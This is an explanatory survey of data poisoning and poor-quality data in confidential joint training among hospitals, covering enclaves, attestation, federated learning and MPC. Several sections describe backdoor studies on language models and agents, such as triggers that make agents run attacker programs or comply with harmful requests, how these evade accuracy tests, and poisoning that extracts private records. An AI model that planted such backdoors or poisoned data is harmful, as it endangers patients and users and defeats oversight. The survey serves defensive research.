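# Data poisoning and data quality in joint training when contributors' data stay hidden

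## Joint training on data that contributors cannot inspect

Joint training produces one machine-learning model from the data of several organisations, called contributors, that do not show one another their data. Each contributor has too little data, or too narrow a sample, to train a good model alone, but law, trade secrecy or rivalry keeps them from exchanging files. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of hospitals that need to combine patient data for reliable diagnostic models, and manufacturers that want to detect faults together with their suppliers. Other examples, from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), are banks with records of financial crime and companies with logs of attacks on their networks.

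The secrecy also prevents contributors from judging one another's datasets in the usual way, by inspecting them. They cannot look through the files for data poisoning, in which a contributor supplies training data chosen to make the finished model behave as that contributor wants. They also cannot look for poor-quality data (mislabelled, duplicated, fabricated or unrepresentative), which contributors sometimes supply without bad intent.

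Suppose ten hospitals each supply 100,000 patient records to train a model that diagnoses a disease, so that each hospital provides a tenth of the one million records. A record consists of an image or a set of measurements, plus a label giving a doctor's diagnosis. The training program feeds the model a small batch of records, compares its answers with the labels, and computes the gradient, which shows how to change the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. It changes the weights slightly and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. Every weight in the finished model therefore depends on a great many records, and nobody can tell from the weights which hospital is responsible for which behaviour.

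Organisations in this position tend to pool their records in a cloud account with standard security, which Allen and colleagues describe as access controls, logging, encryption of stored files, and data-use agreements that satisfy HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. Training is fast, but the hospitals must trust the cloud provider, and anyone with the right permissions can open the pooled records. That access is a risk to patients, but it also allows a data engineer to notice a bad batch.

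### Keys, hashes, signatures and enclaves

Protected joint training relies on encryption keys, hashes and digital signatures. An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to turn data into unreadable text and back again. A hash is a short string of fixed length that software computes from a file of any size. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it against the signer's public key to confirm who signed the message and that it has not changed since.

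An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a processor-protected area of a computer whose memory neither the machine's owner nor its operating system can read or alter. Early enclaves had little protected memory. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018), in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, had 128 megabytes and no graphics processor, so their system kept only the first layers of the neural network inside the enclave and ran the rest outside it. AMD's SEV-SNP (2020) and Intel's TDX (2021) then extended this protection to a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor has had a confidential mode in general release since June 2024. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, used an H100 in this mode to fine-tune a twelve-layer language model on their joint-training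 system, Citadel++. In one test, computing the gradients took 93.9% less time than on enclaves without a graphics processor. Allen and colleagues caution that designers built these protections to stop attackers who control the software, not attackers with physical access to the machine.

Remote attestation lets a remote party check which code is running in an enclave before trusting it. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code and data loaded into it. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key whose authenticity traces back to the manufacturer. A hospital that knows the hash of the program it agreed to can compare it with the measurement.

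### The path of one record

Suppose the ten hospitals choose enclave training, and follow one record from Hospital 7.

Before any data moves, the hospitals agree on a program that sets the model's architecture, the training settings, how the data are prepared and the form of the output. In CalTrain all participants can validate this code, so each knows what measurement to expect. Chen and colleagues let the model's owner keep the model and the training code secret as well. Contributors then inspect only the open-source service code, which runs the secret code in a process with no outside network connection and a fresh file system at every training step.

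Hospital 7 encrypts the record on its own premises, using a cipher that also produces an authentication tag, a value used to detect any later change to the file. It uploads the result to ordinary cloud storage. The storage provider can see the file's size but cannot read its contents. In CalTrain, contributors release the labels unencrypted, so the provider can see those too. Many hospitals would object to this when the label is a diagnosis.

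Next the hospital checks the enclave. In the protocol of Thijsman and colleagues, the hospital's software sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. A program inside the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, private and public, and asks the processor for a report

ρ = Attest(μ, H(pk), n)

in which μ is the measurement, H(pk) the hash of the new public key and n the nonce. The nonce rules out a replay of some older report, and the public key ties later messages to this enclave and no other. The program also signs a manifest, a list of the participants, the software components, the permitted flows of data between them and the permitted outputs. If the manufacturer's signature, the measurement, the nonce or the manifest fails the hospital's check, the hospital sends nothing further. Up to this point nobody outside the hospital has learned anything from the record itself. (Gu and colleagues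 took this step as given in their prototype and did not carry it out, owing to Intel's licensing of enclaves.)

Once satisfied, the hospital releases its key. In CalTrain, the hospital sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. In Citadel++, it sends the key to a distribution service that itself runs in an enclave. The service attests each training component, hands over the key and then discards its own copy, so a model owner cannot run a second training session on the same records without going back to the hospitals.

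Inside the enclave, the program checks each batch's authentication tag, discards any batch that fails, decrypts the rest, and shuffles the records of all ten hospitals together for training. The record is now readable for the first time since it left Hospital 7, but only to the program. The cloud provider, which owns the machine, sees encrypted memory and how long the job takes, and the other nine hospitals see nothing. Citadel++ separates the parties further by giving each contributor's data its own enclave and adding random masks to the gradients so that the model owner's code can use only a noisy total.

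After training, CalTrain sends the model out of the enclave to every participant, with the layers from inside the enclave encrypted under that participant's own key. A model's weights can reveal information about its training records, so Chen and colleagues add noise under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change a computation's output. The model can also come with an attestation that lets later users check which parties contributed data and how the training ran, which Allen and colleagues count among the method's benefits.

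### Arrangements without a shared enclave

Federated learning leaves the records where they are. A coordinator sends the current model to the ten hospitals, each hospital computes an update on its own 100,000 records, and the coordinator averages the updates into a new model and sends that out again. The updates reveal less than the records, but they still reveal something about them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Such a model usually has weights for individual words that change only when the user types those words, so an update amounts to a list of the words the user has typed.

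Secure aggregation hides individual updates by showing the coordinator only their sum. Every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 100. A and B agree on 30, A and C on 85, and B and C on 50. A sends 5 + 30 + 85 = 120, which becomes 20. B sends 7 − 30 + 50 = 27. C sends 9 − 85 − 50 = −126, which becomes 74. The coordinator adds 20, 27 and 74 to get 121, which becomes 21, the correct total. None of the three numbers it receives reveals anything by itself about a hospital's value. A real update is a vector of perhaps millions of such values, and the full protocol has further rounds to handle participants who drop out partway through.

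The coordinator cannot test Hospital 7's update because secure aggregation hides it. Without secure aggregation, the coordinator could compare the hospitals' updates with one another, but it could also infer private data from them. Bonawitz and colleagues did not set out to solve this problem. All their threat models assume that users follow the protocol honestly and that the server may be curious or deceitful.

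Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a cryptographic method that lets several servers compute on data none of them can read. Each hospital splits every number into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. The servers train on the shares, exchanging messages as they go, and end up with shares of the finished model. The data stay secret as long as no more than an agreed number of servers collude. MPC is very slow. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model with seven billion weights to produce text under a leading MPC system, compared with a slowdown of under 7% for a model of similar size on enclave hardware.

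MPC servers could in principle test the hidden records as part of the computation. But *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) points out that the standard definition of MPC security ignores data owners with poisoned data. A protocol meets the definition if the servers compute the agreed function correctly on whatever inputs they receive and learn nothing beyond the output. In the paper's experiments, one poisoned contributor out of twenty was enough to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger worked every time, and ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the backdoor.

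An enclave has an advantage here because its code can read the records of all ten hospitals. It can count duplicates, compare one hospital's labels with another's, or score every batch against a trusted sample, all at close to normal speed. But people cannot read the records, so somebody has to write the tests before seeing the data, and the hospitals have to agree on them in advance. If a test flags 400 unusual records, nobody can open them to find out why without breaking the promise of secrecy.

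### What attestation leaves open

Gu and colleagues write that "data confidentiality is in conflict with model accountability". They were referring to distributed schemes such as federated learning, where a contributor can exploit the fact that nobody else sees its data, and a user who later meets a wrong prediction cannot trace it to the records that caused it. Moving the data into an enclave does not fully solve the first problem. CalTrain authenticates every contributor and rejects data from unregistered sources, but its designers concede that a registered contributor can still submit poisoned or mislabelled data.

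Attestation shows which code ran and that the inputs arrived unaltered, but it is no evidence that the contributors supplied honest data. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design for running a language model over several parties' private inputs. The enclave hashes each party's input and signs the hash, which certifies that the computation used exactly that input without revealing it. For the ten hospitals, a full set of such statements would establish that the enclave is genuine, that it runs the agreed program, and that the program trained on exactly the batch Hospital 7 encrypted. If Hospital 7 changes 5,000 diagnoses from "diseased" to "healthy" before encrypting the batch, every one of those checks still passes. Allen and colleagues make the same point about software that fetches data from websites. Such software can prove that a weather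 report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

Chen and colleagues discuss poisoning in a few sentences. Citing earlier work, they argue that enclaves can check whether datasets are useful without exposing them. They also argue that their key service ties each dataset to the agreed training session, so nobody can alter it after upload. This prevents substitution, but it does not protect against a dataset that was already bad when it was encrypted. Their experiments measure accuracy and speed and include no poisoning attack.

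Even the evidence about code can be incomplete. Thijsman and colleagues note that the most basic attestation of a confidential virtual machine covers the hardware, the firmware and the state at launch, but may not measure programs that load afterwards. *INTCC* (2026) raises a related problem with interactive sessions, where a measurement at launch cannot approve in advance what analysts will do with the data. This is less of a problem for a training job with a fixed program. But if the agreed test for duplicate records is in a component that loads after launch, the hospitals have no proof that the test ran unless the attestation also covers that component.

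### Malicious, compromised and careless contributors

A registered contributor with a valid key and tag can submit bad data for different reasons, and Gu and colleagues' threat model includes three of them.

A malicious contributor poisons its data on purpose. If the training code is open to every participant, this contributor can read the tests for bad data and prepare records that pass them.

A compromised contributor is honest, but an outsider has broken into its systems. If the outsider uploads files directly to the training server, they fail the tag check because the outsider lacks the hospital's key, and the enclave discards them. But records that the outsider adds to the hospital's own database before encryption pass the check, and the hospital may vouch for them in good faith.

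A careless contributor has simply kept poor records. Gu and colleagues examined VGG-Face, a collection of face photographs widely used in research, while tracing a wrong prediction back to the images behind it. Of 1,000 images filed under one actor, 49.7% showed him, 24.3% plainly showed somebody else, and 26.0% had broken links. They could check this because the images are public.

The three cases are hard for a program inside the enclave to distinguish. If five thousand sick patients are marked healthy, the cause may be sabotage by the hospital's management, an intruder, or a fault in the script that exported the records. Only the malicious contributor has both the motive and the inside knowledge to adapt when a test catches it, so a test that reliably finds export faults may be of little use against sabotage.

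## What poisoned and poor-quality contributions do to a model

How much harm Hospital 7 does by marking 5,000 sick patients as healthy depends mostly on the other 995,000 records. Training pulls a model towards the frequencies in its data. When 90% of the patients with a certain kind of scan have the label "diseased", a well-trained model gives a new patient with such a scan a probability of disease near 0.9. Let p stand for that probability, and s for the share of diseased patients of this kind whose label Hospital 7 has changed. The model's estimate then falls to about

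p′ = (1 − s)p

If the pool contains 100,000 diseased patients with similar scans, the share of bad records, s, is 5%. The estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.855, so a doctor who treats anything above 0.5 as disease still gets the same answers. But if the 5,000 patients all have a rare form of the disease, with only 8,000 cases in the whole pool, s is 62.5%, the estimate falls to 0.34, and the model classifies these patients as healthy. Real networks follow label frequencies only roughly, but bad records still do the most damage where few good records contradict them.

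### Three aims of poisoning

A poisoner may simply want to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 security studies, lists sabotage and the undermining of rival health systems among the possible motives. If Hospital 7 reverses every diagnosis it supplies, a tenth of all labels are wrong, and a patient whose true probability of disease is p gets an estimate of about 0.1 + 0.8p. A patient at 0.9 gets 0.82, which still correctly indicates that disease is likely. But the estimate can no longer fall below 0.1, so a screening program that refers everyone above 5% would refer every patient. For this crude attack, the poisoner has to corrupt a large share of the data, and an ordinary accuracy test on clean records will probably detect the damage.

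Poisoning can also cause errors on chosen inputs without changing the model's other behaviour. Abtahi and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a hospital network's radiology model misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The errors look like known disparities in care, so nobody raises an alarm until a review of patient outcomes years later. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes language models that learned from poisoned samples to recommend harmful pairs of drugs, recommend vaccines less often and suggest more scans. These errors became more frequent as the poisoned share of the samples rose.

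A poisoner who plants a backdoor controls when the error appears. A backdoored diagnostic model might read every scan correctly except those with a particular small mark, which it always calls healthy. Anyone who can add the mark to a scan can then make the model miss a disease.

These aims overlap, since a poisoner can use a trigger to cause either general failure or a single chosen error. Separately, poisoned records can help their supplier expose other contributors' private data.

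### Why a backdoored model passes accuracy tests

Hospitals normally test a model on records that they kept out of training. Let a be the model's accuracy on ordinary records, b its accuracy on records that contain the trigger, and q the share of test records that contain it. The test measures

accuracy = (1 − q)a + qb

A poisoner picks a trigger that real records do not contain, so the model's behavior on records with the trigger does not affect its accuracy on a test set of real records. Even if the trigger appeared in five of 10,000 test records and the model got all five wrong, measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, chance alone moves the result of a test that size by about 0.3 points.

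Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in language model agents, whose output runs as commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent would download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests of reasoning and common sense, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on clean data. The poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the attack prompts with the trigger removed.

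Forced errors can escape testing too, because a general test contains few questions on the targeted subject. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, apparently a later version of the study of drug and vaccine advice, reports that poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on three medical benchmarks. A hospital could catch such an error by testing the affected group of patients separately, but it would need a reason to suspect that group. To catch a backdoor, it would have to guess the trigger.

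### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. Even a tiny percentage of a large model's training data is a huge amount of text, so larger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

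The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

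The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a short trigger phrase. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during training without further preparing the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. They compared the perplexity of the models' continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown of the text.

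Training on 100 poisoned documents did not reliably implant the backdoor, but 250 implanted it in models of all four sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. In Anthropic's plots from the study, the 2-billion-weight model began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 200 poisoned documents, whether it was given half the normal amount of clean text, the normal amount or double.

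Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also studied fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The trigger made the fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The fine-tuned models also behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester who guessed a similar phrase would see nothing wrong.

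The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor varies with the model and the behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a different backdoor and found that none implanted it with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

The formula at the start of this section suggests one reason why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The trigger occurs only in poisoned documents, so 100% of the documents that contain it are poisoned, however much clean text is added. No clean document teaches the model that something else should follow the trigger. Clean data can still weaken the association, because each training step changes the same weights. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset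 the dilution.

False statements about ordinary subjects are a different case, since true statements in the same data contradict them. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 tested this kind of poisoning. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where Eric Oermann and his team work, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, by inserting AI-written medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open benchmarks could not identify the poisoned models. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary for patient-safety staff, also concludes that a small amount of misinformation can make models harmful.

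The 0.001% figure does not apply directly to other datasets. The Pile holds about 800 gigabytes, so 0.001% would be around 8 megabytes, or a few thousand pages of false medical text. The same share of the hospitals' million records is ten records, and nobody has shown that ten poisoned records would be enough to affect a model.

Souly and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their study. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger ones. It is also unclear whether it holds for more complicated behaviours, such as planting faults in computer code, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

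### Whether backdoors survive later training

A hospital that receives the joint model will often fine-tune it on its own patients' data, and might hope that this removes anything another contributor planted.

Souly and colleagues found some evidence that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. After planting a language-switching backdoor, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack's success slowly declined. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

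Hu and colleagues then tested whether poisoning survives a complete training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. Every model was then trained on clean data in three more stages: fine-tuning on example conversations and tasks, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning (improvement by trial and error) on command-line tasks. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the attacker's command. This is a generous measure of success, but a deployed agent may well encounter a trigger many times.

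The attack worked best when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that might appear in a user's own request. Its success rate on the largest model was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after the first, second and third clean stages. The rate increased with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a trigger of rare characters, which the attacker has to slip into something the agent reads, the rate on the largest model was only 10.5% after all three stages.

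The success rates were low right after the first, poisoned stage of training because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning taught them that format. A hospital could therefore test a joint model on delivery, find no backdoor, and then bring it out by adapting the model to its own work.

The success rate depended heavily on the amount of poison. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, about half a million documents, a run with the rare-character trigger ended with a success rate of 20.0%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rate was only 1.4%. Each of the lower doses was tested in a single run, and a dose between these two gave 0.8%, so the figures are noisy. They are still good evidence against treating 250 as a universal threshold. The trend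 with model size is more worrying, though a model with 4 billion weights is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and Hu and colleagues could not afford to test whether the trend continues.

### What 250 records mean for ten hospitals

For Hospital 7, 250 records are 0.25% of its own 100,000 and 0.025% of the pooled million. Abtahi and colleagues use the same proportion in their lung-cancer example, and say that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care models regardless of dataset size. They ran no experiments, and the success rates they cite come from earlier work. Patient records also differ from the documents in the gibberish experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. The threshold for a diagnostic model could be lower than 250 or much higher.

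But a contributor to a joint model can poison far more of the data than an outsider who plants text on the web. Suppose a backdoor needed 0.1% of the training data, the dose at which Hu and colleagues got their strongest results. That is 1,000 of the million pooled records, or 1% of what Hospital 7 supplies. With ten hospitals, one contributor can therefore supply enough poisoned records whether a backdoor requires a fixed number or a fixed share of the data.

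If the requirement is 0.1% of the pool and a thousand hospitals join, the pool contains 100 million records and a poisoner needs 100,000, which is every record it has. Honest newcomers would protect the group by diluting the poison. If the requirement is a fixed 250 records, newcomers do not protect the group, and the poisoned records could come from any of the thousand hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues note that the attack needs no special privileges within a hospital, because radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators can all reach the systems that collect training data. The clean records may even help hide the attack. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, models trained on more poisoned than clean examples often misbehaved without the trigger as well, which made them easy to catch.

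Because the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records, it also undermines any rule that tolerates a percentage of bad ones. If the hospitals accept any dataset in which no more than 1% of records fail the enclave's tests, Hospital 7 could submit 1,000 failing records, four times the 250 the attack needs. Testing only a sample can also miss the attack. If the enclave examines 400 random records from Hospital 7, it has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. If it draws the 400 from the whole pool, the chance is under 10%. In either case, drawing a poisoned record helps only if the test recognises it.

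### Poor data without malice

Honest mistakes change a model, just as sabotage does. Random label errors are the mildest fault. If Hospital 7 gets 10% of its diagnoses wrong at random, 1% of the pooled labels are wrong, and the model's estimate for a patient falls from 0.9 to about 0.892. Poisoning experiments give a rough measure of how much scattered junk a model tolerates. Souly and colleagues put up to 500 documents with long stretches of random text into their training sets, and the models still wrote normally when the prompt didn't contain the trigger.

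Systematic errors are worse because they all push the model in the same direction. Suppose Hospital 7 treats most of the region's cases of a rare disease, and its software labels every early case as healthy. Few records from other hospitals contradict these labels, so the model learns the mistake. The usual test won't find it. If the hospitals set aside a tenth of the pooled records for testing, those records contain the same wrong labels, and the model is marked correct for repeating them. False medical statements like those in the *Nature Medicine* study would presumably mislead a model just as much if a contributor had copied them in good faith.

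Duplicates give some patients too much weight. Suppose Hospital 7 has only 10,000 patients but exports each record ten times. It appears to supply its full 100,000 records, but the pool contains only 910,000 distinct ones, and each of Hospital 7's patients has ten times as much weight in training as any other patient. If these patients are unusually old, the model will be skewed towards older patients. Duplicates also make testing unreliable. When the program sets aside test records at random, nearly every duplicated patient in the test also appears in the training data, so the model can score well by memorizing. Duplicates weaken privacy too, because ten copies of a patient's record can have up to ten times the influence that differential privacy allows a single record. Some duplication is innocent, as when a patient attends two hospitals, but a contributor whose reward depends on the number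 of records has a reason to duplicate them deliberately.

Two hospitals can also disagree without either being wrong. One may record borderline scans as "diseased" and the other as "healthy". If they supply equal numbers of these scans, the model gives such patients a probability near 0.5, although each hospital was sure of its own answer. Or the model may learn to recognise each hospital from traces of its scanners and copy that hospital's convention, which doesn't help a new hospital with different machines. Differences in units cause similar trouble. A blood glucose of 100 milligrams per decilitre is the same as 5.6 millimoles per litre, but if a program reads the 5.6 as milligrams per decilitre, the value indicates a patient close to death. Each hospital's data would pass its own checks, and only comparing the datasets reveals the fault.

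Fabricating records falls between carelessness and attack, since a contributor may not want to harm the model, only to get a copy without supplying all the required data. Suppose the agreement requires 100,000 records, and Hospital 7 has 20,000 and invents the rest. If the invented scans look real and their diagnoses are coin flips, 8% of the pool is noise, and the estimate for a patient at 0.9 drops to about 0.87. The other nine hospitals would hardly notice. They would believe they had trained on a million patients when they had trained on 920,000, and they would have given the model to a partner that supplied a fifth of its share. A more careful cheat could generate records that resemble the average patient, which would do even less visible damage but would teach the model nothing new and make rare conditions look rarer than they are.

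Outsiders might fabricate records too. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scheme in which a group of people book real appointments and recite scripted symptoms, so that the software that writes up consultations adds false histories to the hospital's files. The hospital would have no reason to doubt these records, since each would come from a real visit to one of its own doctors. The researchers estimate that the scheme would cost 50,000 to 200,000 dollars, but they know of no precedent and give the scenario their lowest confidence rating.

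## Poisoning that exposes other contributors' private data

Hospital 7 may be more interested in the other nine hospitals' patient records than in the joint model's diagnoses. The enclave never shows Hospital 7 those records, but the hospital receives the model at the end of training. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of joint training under encryption, that the finished model can still leak data that was encrypted during training.

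A contributor can also make the model leak more than it otherwise would, by choosing its own training records for that purpose. Every attestation check still passes, and the leak leaves the enclave inside the model. (Other outputs can leak too, including an accept-or-reject answer from a check inside the enclave.)

### What a model reveals without poisoning

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical trial, where taking part may reveal a person's diagnosis. If the hospitals' pool contained only cancer patients, membership would reveal that a person had cancer.

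In attribute inference, an attacker who knows most of a record infers the rest. For example, an attacker who knows a man's age, job and postcode may infer whether he has a psychiatric diagnosis. Data extraction recovers a secret string, such as an identity number, that appeared in a language model's training text.

These attacks rely on the effect that individual records have on a model's weights. A model usually does slightly better on a record it trained on than on a similar one it hasn't seen. To test whether a record was in the training data, the attacker compares the model's confidence in the record's correct label with that of other models the attacker has trained, some with the record and some without. For most records, the two groups of models are about equally confident. The attack works mainly on outliers, records so unusual that a model gets them right only if it trained on them.

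The true-positive rate of such an attack is the share of members it identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. Researchers now tend to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because an attacker who mistakes a quarter of non-members for members learns little about any one person.

### How mislabelled records expose an ordinary patient

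Tramèr and colleagues showed that poisoning can expose typical records, which are normally safe from privacy attacks. Like a contributor to enclave training, their attacker adds some records to the training set once, takes no other part in training, and then only queries the finished model.

Suppose Hospital 7 wants to know whether a certain scan, which shows disease, is in the pool. It can submit a few near-copies of the scan labelled "healthy". If the pool also contains the real record, labelled "diseased", that record becomes an outlier, and the model can classify it correctly only by memorising it. The model's confidence in "diseased" is therefore close to zero if the real record is absent and noticeably higher if it is present. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would be confident in "diseased" whether or not another hospital had supplied the scan.

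In one example from the experiments, models that had trained on a picture of a ship were 99.99% to 100% confident that it was a ship, and models that had not were 99.98% to 100% confident, which was too similar to tell the two cases apart. Adding 16 mislabelled copies of the picture to the training data changed the ranges to 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and 0% to 2.4% for those that had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that a model had trained on the original.

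The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Tramèr and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of it and attacked 250 randomly chosen pictures. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a target picture, about 0.03% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, an attack that found half the members also misidentified 24% of non-members as members, and poisoning cut that to 0.05%. The attack improved most on the pictures that had been hardest to attack. For the hardest 5%, four mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, no better than chance, to 43%.

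The 0.03% share is per target. The researchers ran all 250 attacks together to save time, which put up to 4,000 mislabelled pictures beside 25,000 clean ones and lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%. They got similar results with 50 targets. For Hospital 7, eight records would be 0.0008% of the million, but that may not be enough, because the experiments used far smaller training sets.

The attacker has to know the target at least roughly. When it had only a similar-looking picture, the true-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. A patient treated at two hospitals has probably left similar records at both, so hospitals could easily meet this condition. Hospital 7 would still not learn from a positive answer which of the other nine had supplied the record.

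Tramèr and colleagues tested attribute inference by training models to predict income from census data on about 49,000 people, then trying to infer a person's gender from the model and the rest of that person's record. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing from correlations in the population, so it revealed nothing useful about the individual. With 16 poisoned records per target, the true-positive rate rose from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

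In one data extraction experiment, small language models were trained on a Wikipedia text of about three million tokens with random six-digit numbers hidden in it. Without poisoning, an attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses, out of a million possibilities, to find the number. Poisoning reduced this to 230. The attacker inserted 64 pieces of poisoned text, or 0.3% of the dataset, and also chose the text that came before the secret number. A hospital's rival would rarely have that much control. When the attacker couldn't choose the preceding text, the same number of insertions reduced the guesses needed by a factor of about 3.5.

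When two contributors each supply half the data, an attacker can expose the other's records without targeting specific ones. Tramèr and colleagues had one party mislabel all of its data so that most of the other party's records became outliers. At a true-positive rate of 50%, the false-positive rate of membership inference across all of the victim's records dropped from 24% to 3%. A hospital training jointly with nine others would control a much smaller share of the data.

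### Why secure computation does not prevent this

A secure MPC protocol reveals nothing beyond the output of the agreed function. In the standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. The answer leaks exactly one bit whatever sums they enter, so this definition of security gives them the privacy they want.

When parties use secure multi-party computation (MPC) to train a neural network, the output is a model with millions of weights, and it is hard to tell how much it leaks. Tramèr and colleagues add that the amount depends on the inputs, so a party that follows the protocol can increase the leakage just by choosing its data. They conclude that MPC's security model does not cover every malicious strategy that breaches privacy in joint training. Enclaves have the same gap, because they too protect everything except the agreed output.

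The person who poisons a model need not be the one who extracts the private data. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how one attack on a model can strengthen another, treats them as two adversaries who may cooperate. Poisoning widens the difference between a model's behavior on its training records and its behavior on other records, and anyone who can query the model can exploit that difference. An employee of Hospital 7 could therefore plant the poisoned records, and an outsider could extract the private data by querying the public version of the diagnostic service.

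### Extracting secrets that the attacker has never seen

Even with poisoning, an attacker using the *Truth Serum* method had to rank a great many candidate numbers. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model produce the secret directly. Their attacker knows the format of the target records, for instance that a patient's name is followed by a Social Security number, but not the number itself.

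The attack depends on the loss, the error that training reduces. A language model's loss on a piece of text is high when the model gives that text a low probability. A model that has seen many forms normally spreads its probability over many plausible numbers, and a single patient's form changes this only a little. The poison raises the loss on wrong numbers in that patient's form, while ordinary training on the honest hospital's record lowers the loss on the true number. The model can then achieve a low loss only by memorising the true number.

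Al Mamun and colleagues considered three threat models. In the first, the attacker adds records and can also change the training objective. In the second, the attacker only supplies records, and training proceeds normally. In the third, the attacker is one participant in federated learning and fully controls its own local training, but not the coordinator or the other participants. In all three, the attacker extracts the secret by querying the finished model.

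Researchers tested nine language models with between 82 million and 13 billion weights. Six older models trained on Wikipedia text and a public dataset of artificial personal information, and three Llama models trained on question-and-answer collections. The researchers added made-up Social Security and credit card numbers to the data and targeted 100 of them. They counted how many of the 100 each model would produce with a probability above 0.1 or above 0.5. At a probability of 0.5, an attacker who asks twice has a three-in-four chance of seeing the secret.

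| What the attacker controls | Secrets with probability above 0.1 | Secrets with probability above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no poisoning) | 0–15% | 0–1% |
| The training objective | 100% | 99–100% |
| One federated participant in ten | 97–100% | 83–100% |
| Its own data only | 92–100% | 54–100% |

The ranges run from the least to the most affected of the nine models. (Without poisoning, federated training leaked somewhat more than the first row indicates, up to 7% of secrets above 0.5.)

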